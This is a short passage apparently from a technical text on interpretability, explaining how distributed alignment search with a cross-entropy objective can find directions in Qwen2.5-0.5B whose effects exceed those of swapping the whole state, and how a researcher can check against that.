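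Training that rewards larger effects will favour such directions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS with the usual cross-entropy loss found a direction in the last state before the output that moved the model's judgment of film reviews three times as far as replacing the whole review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. They also found that learned directions had an effect at some positions where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. In the worked task, such a result could lead a researcher to think that a transformer reads *a* from a filler letter when it reads it from the first position. To help avoid this mistake, she could swap the whole state at that letter and check the answer at the question mark.
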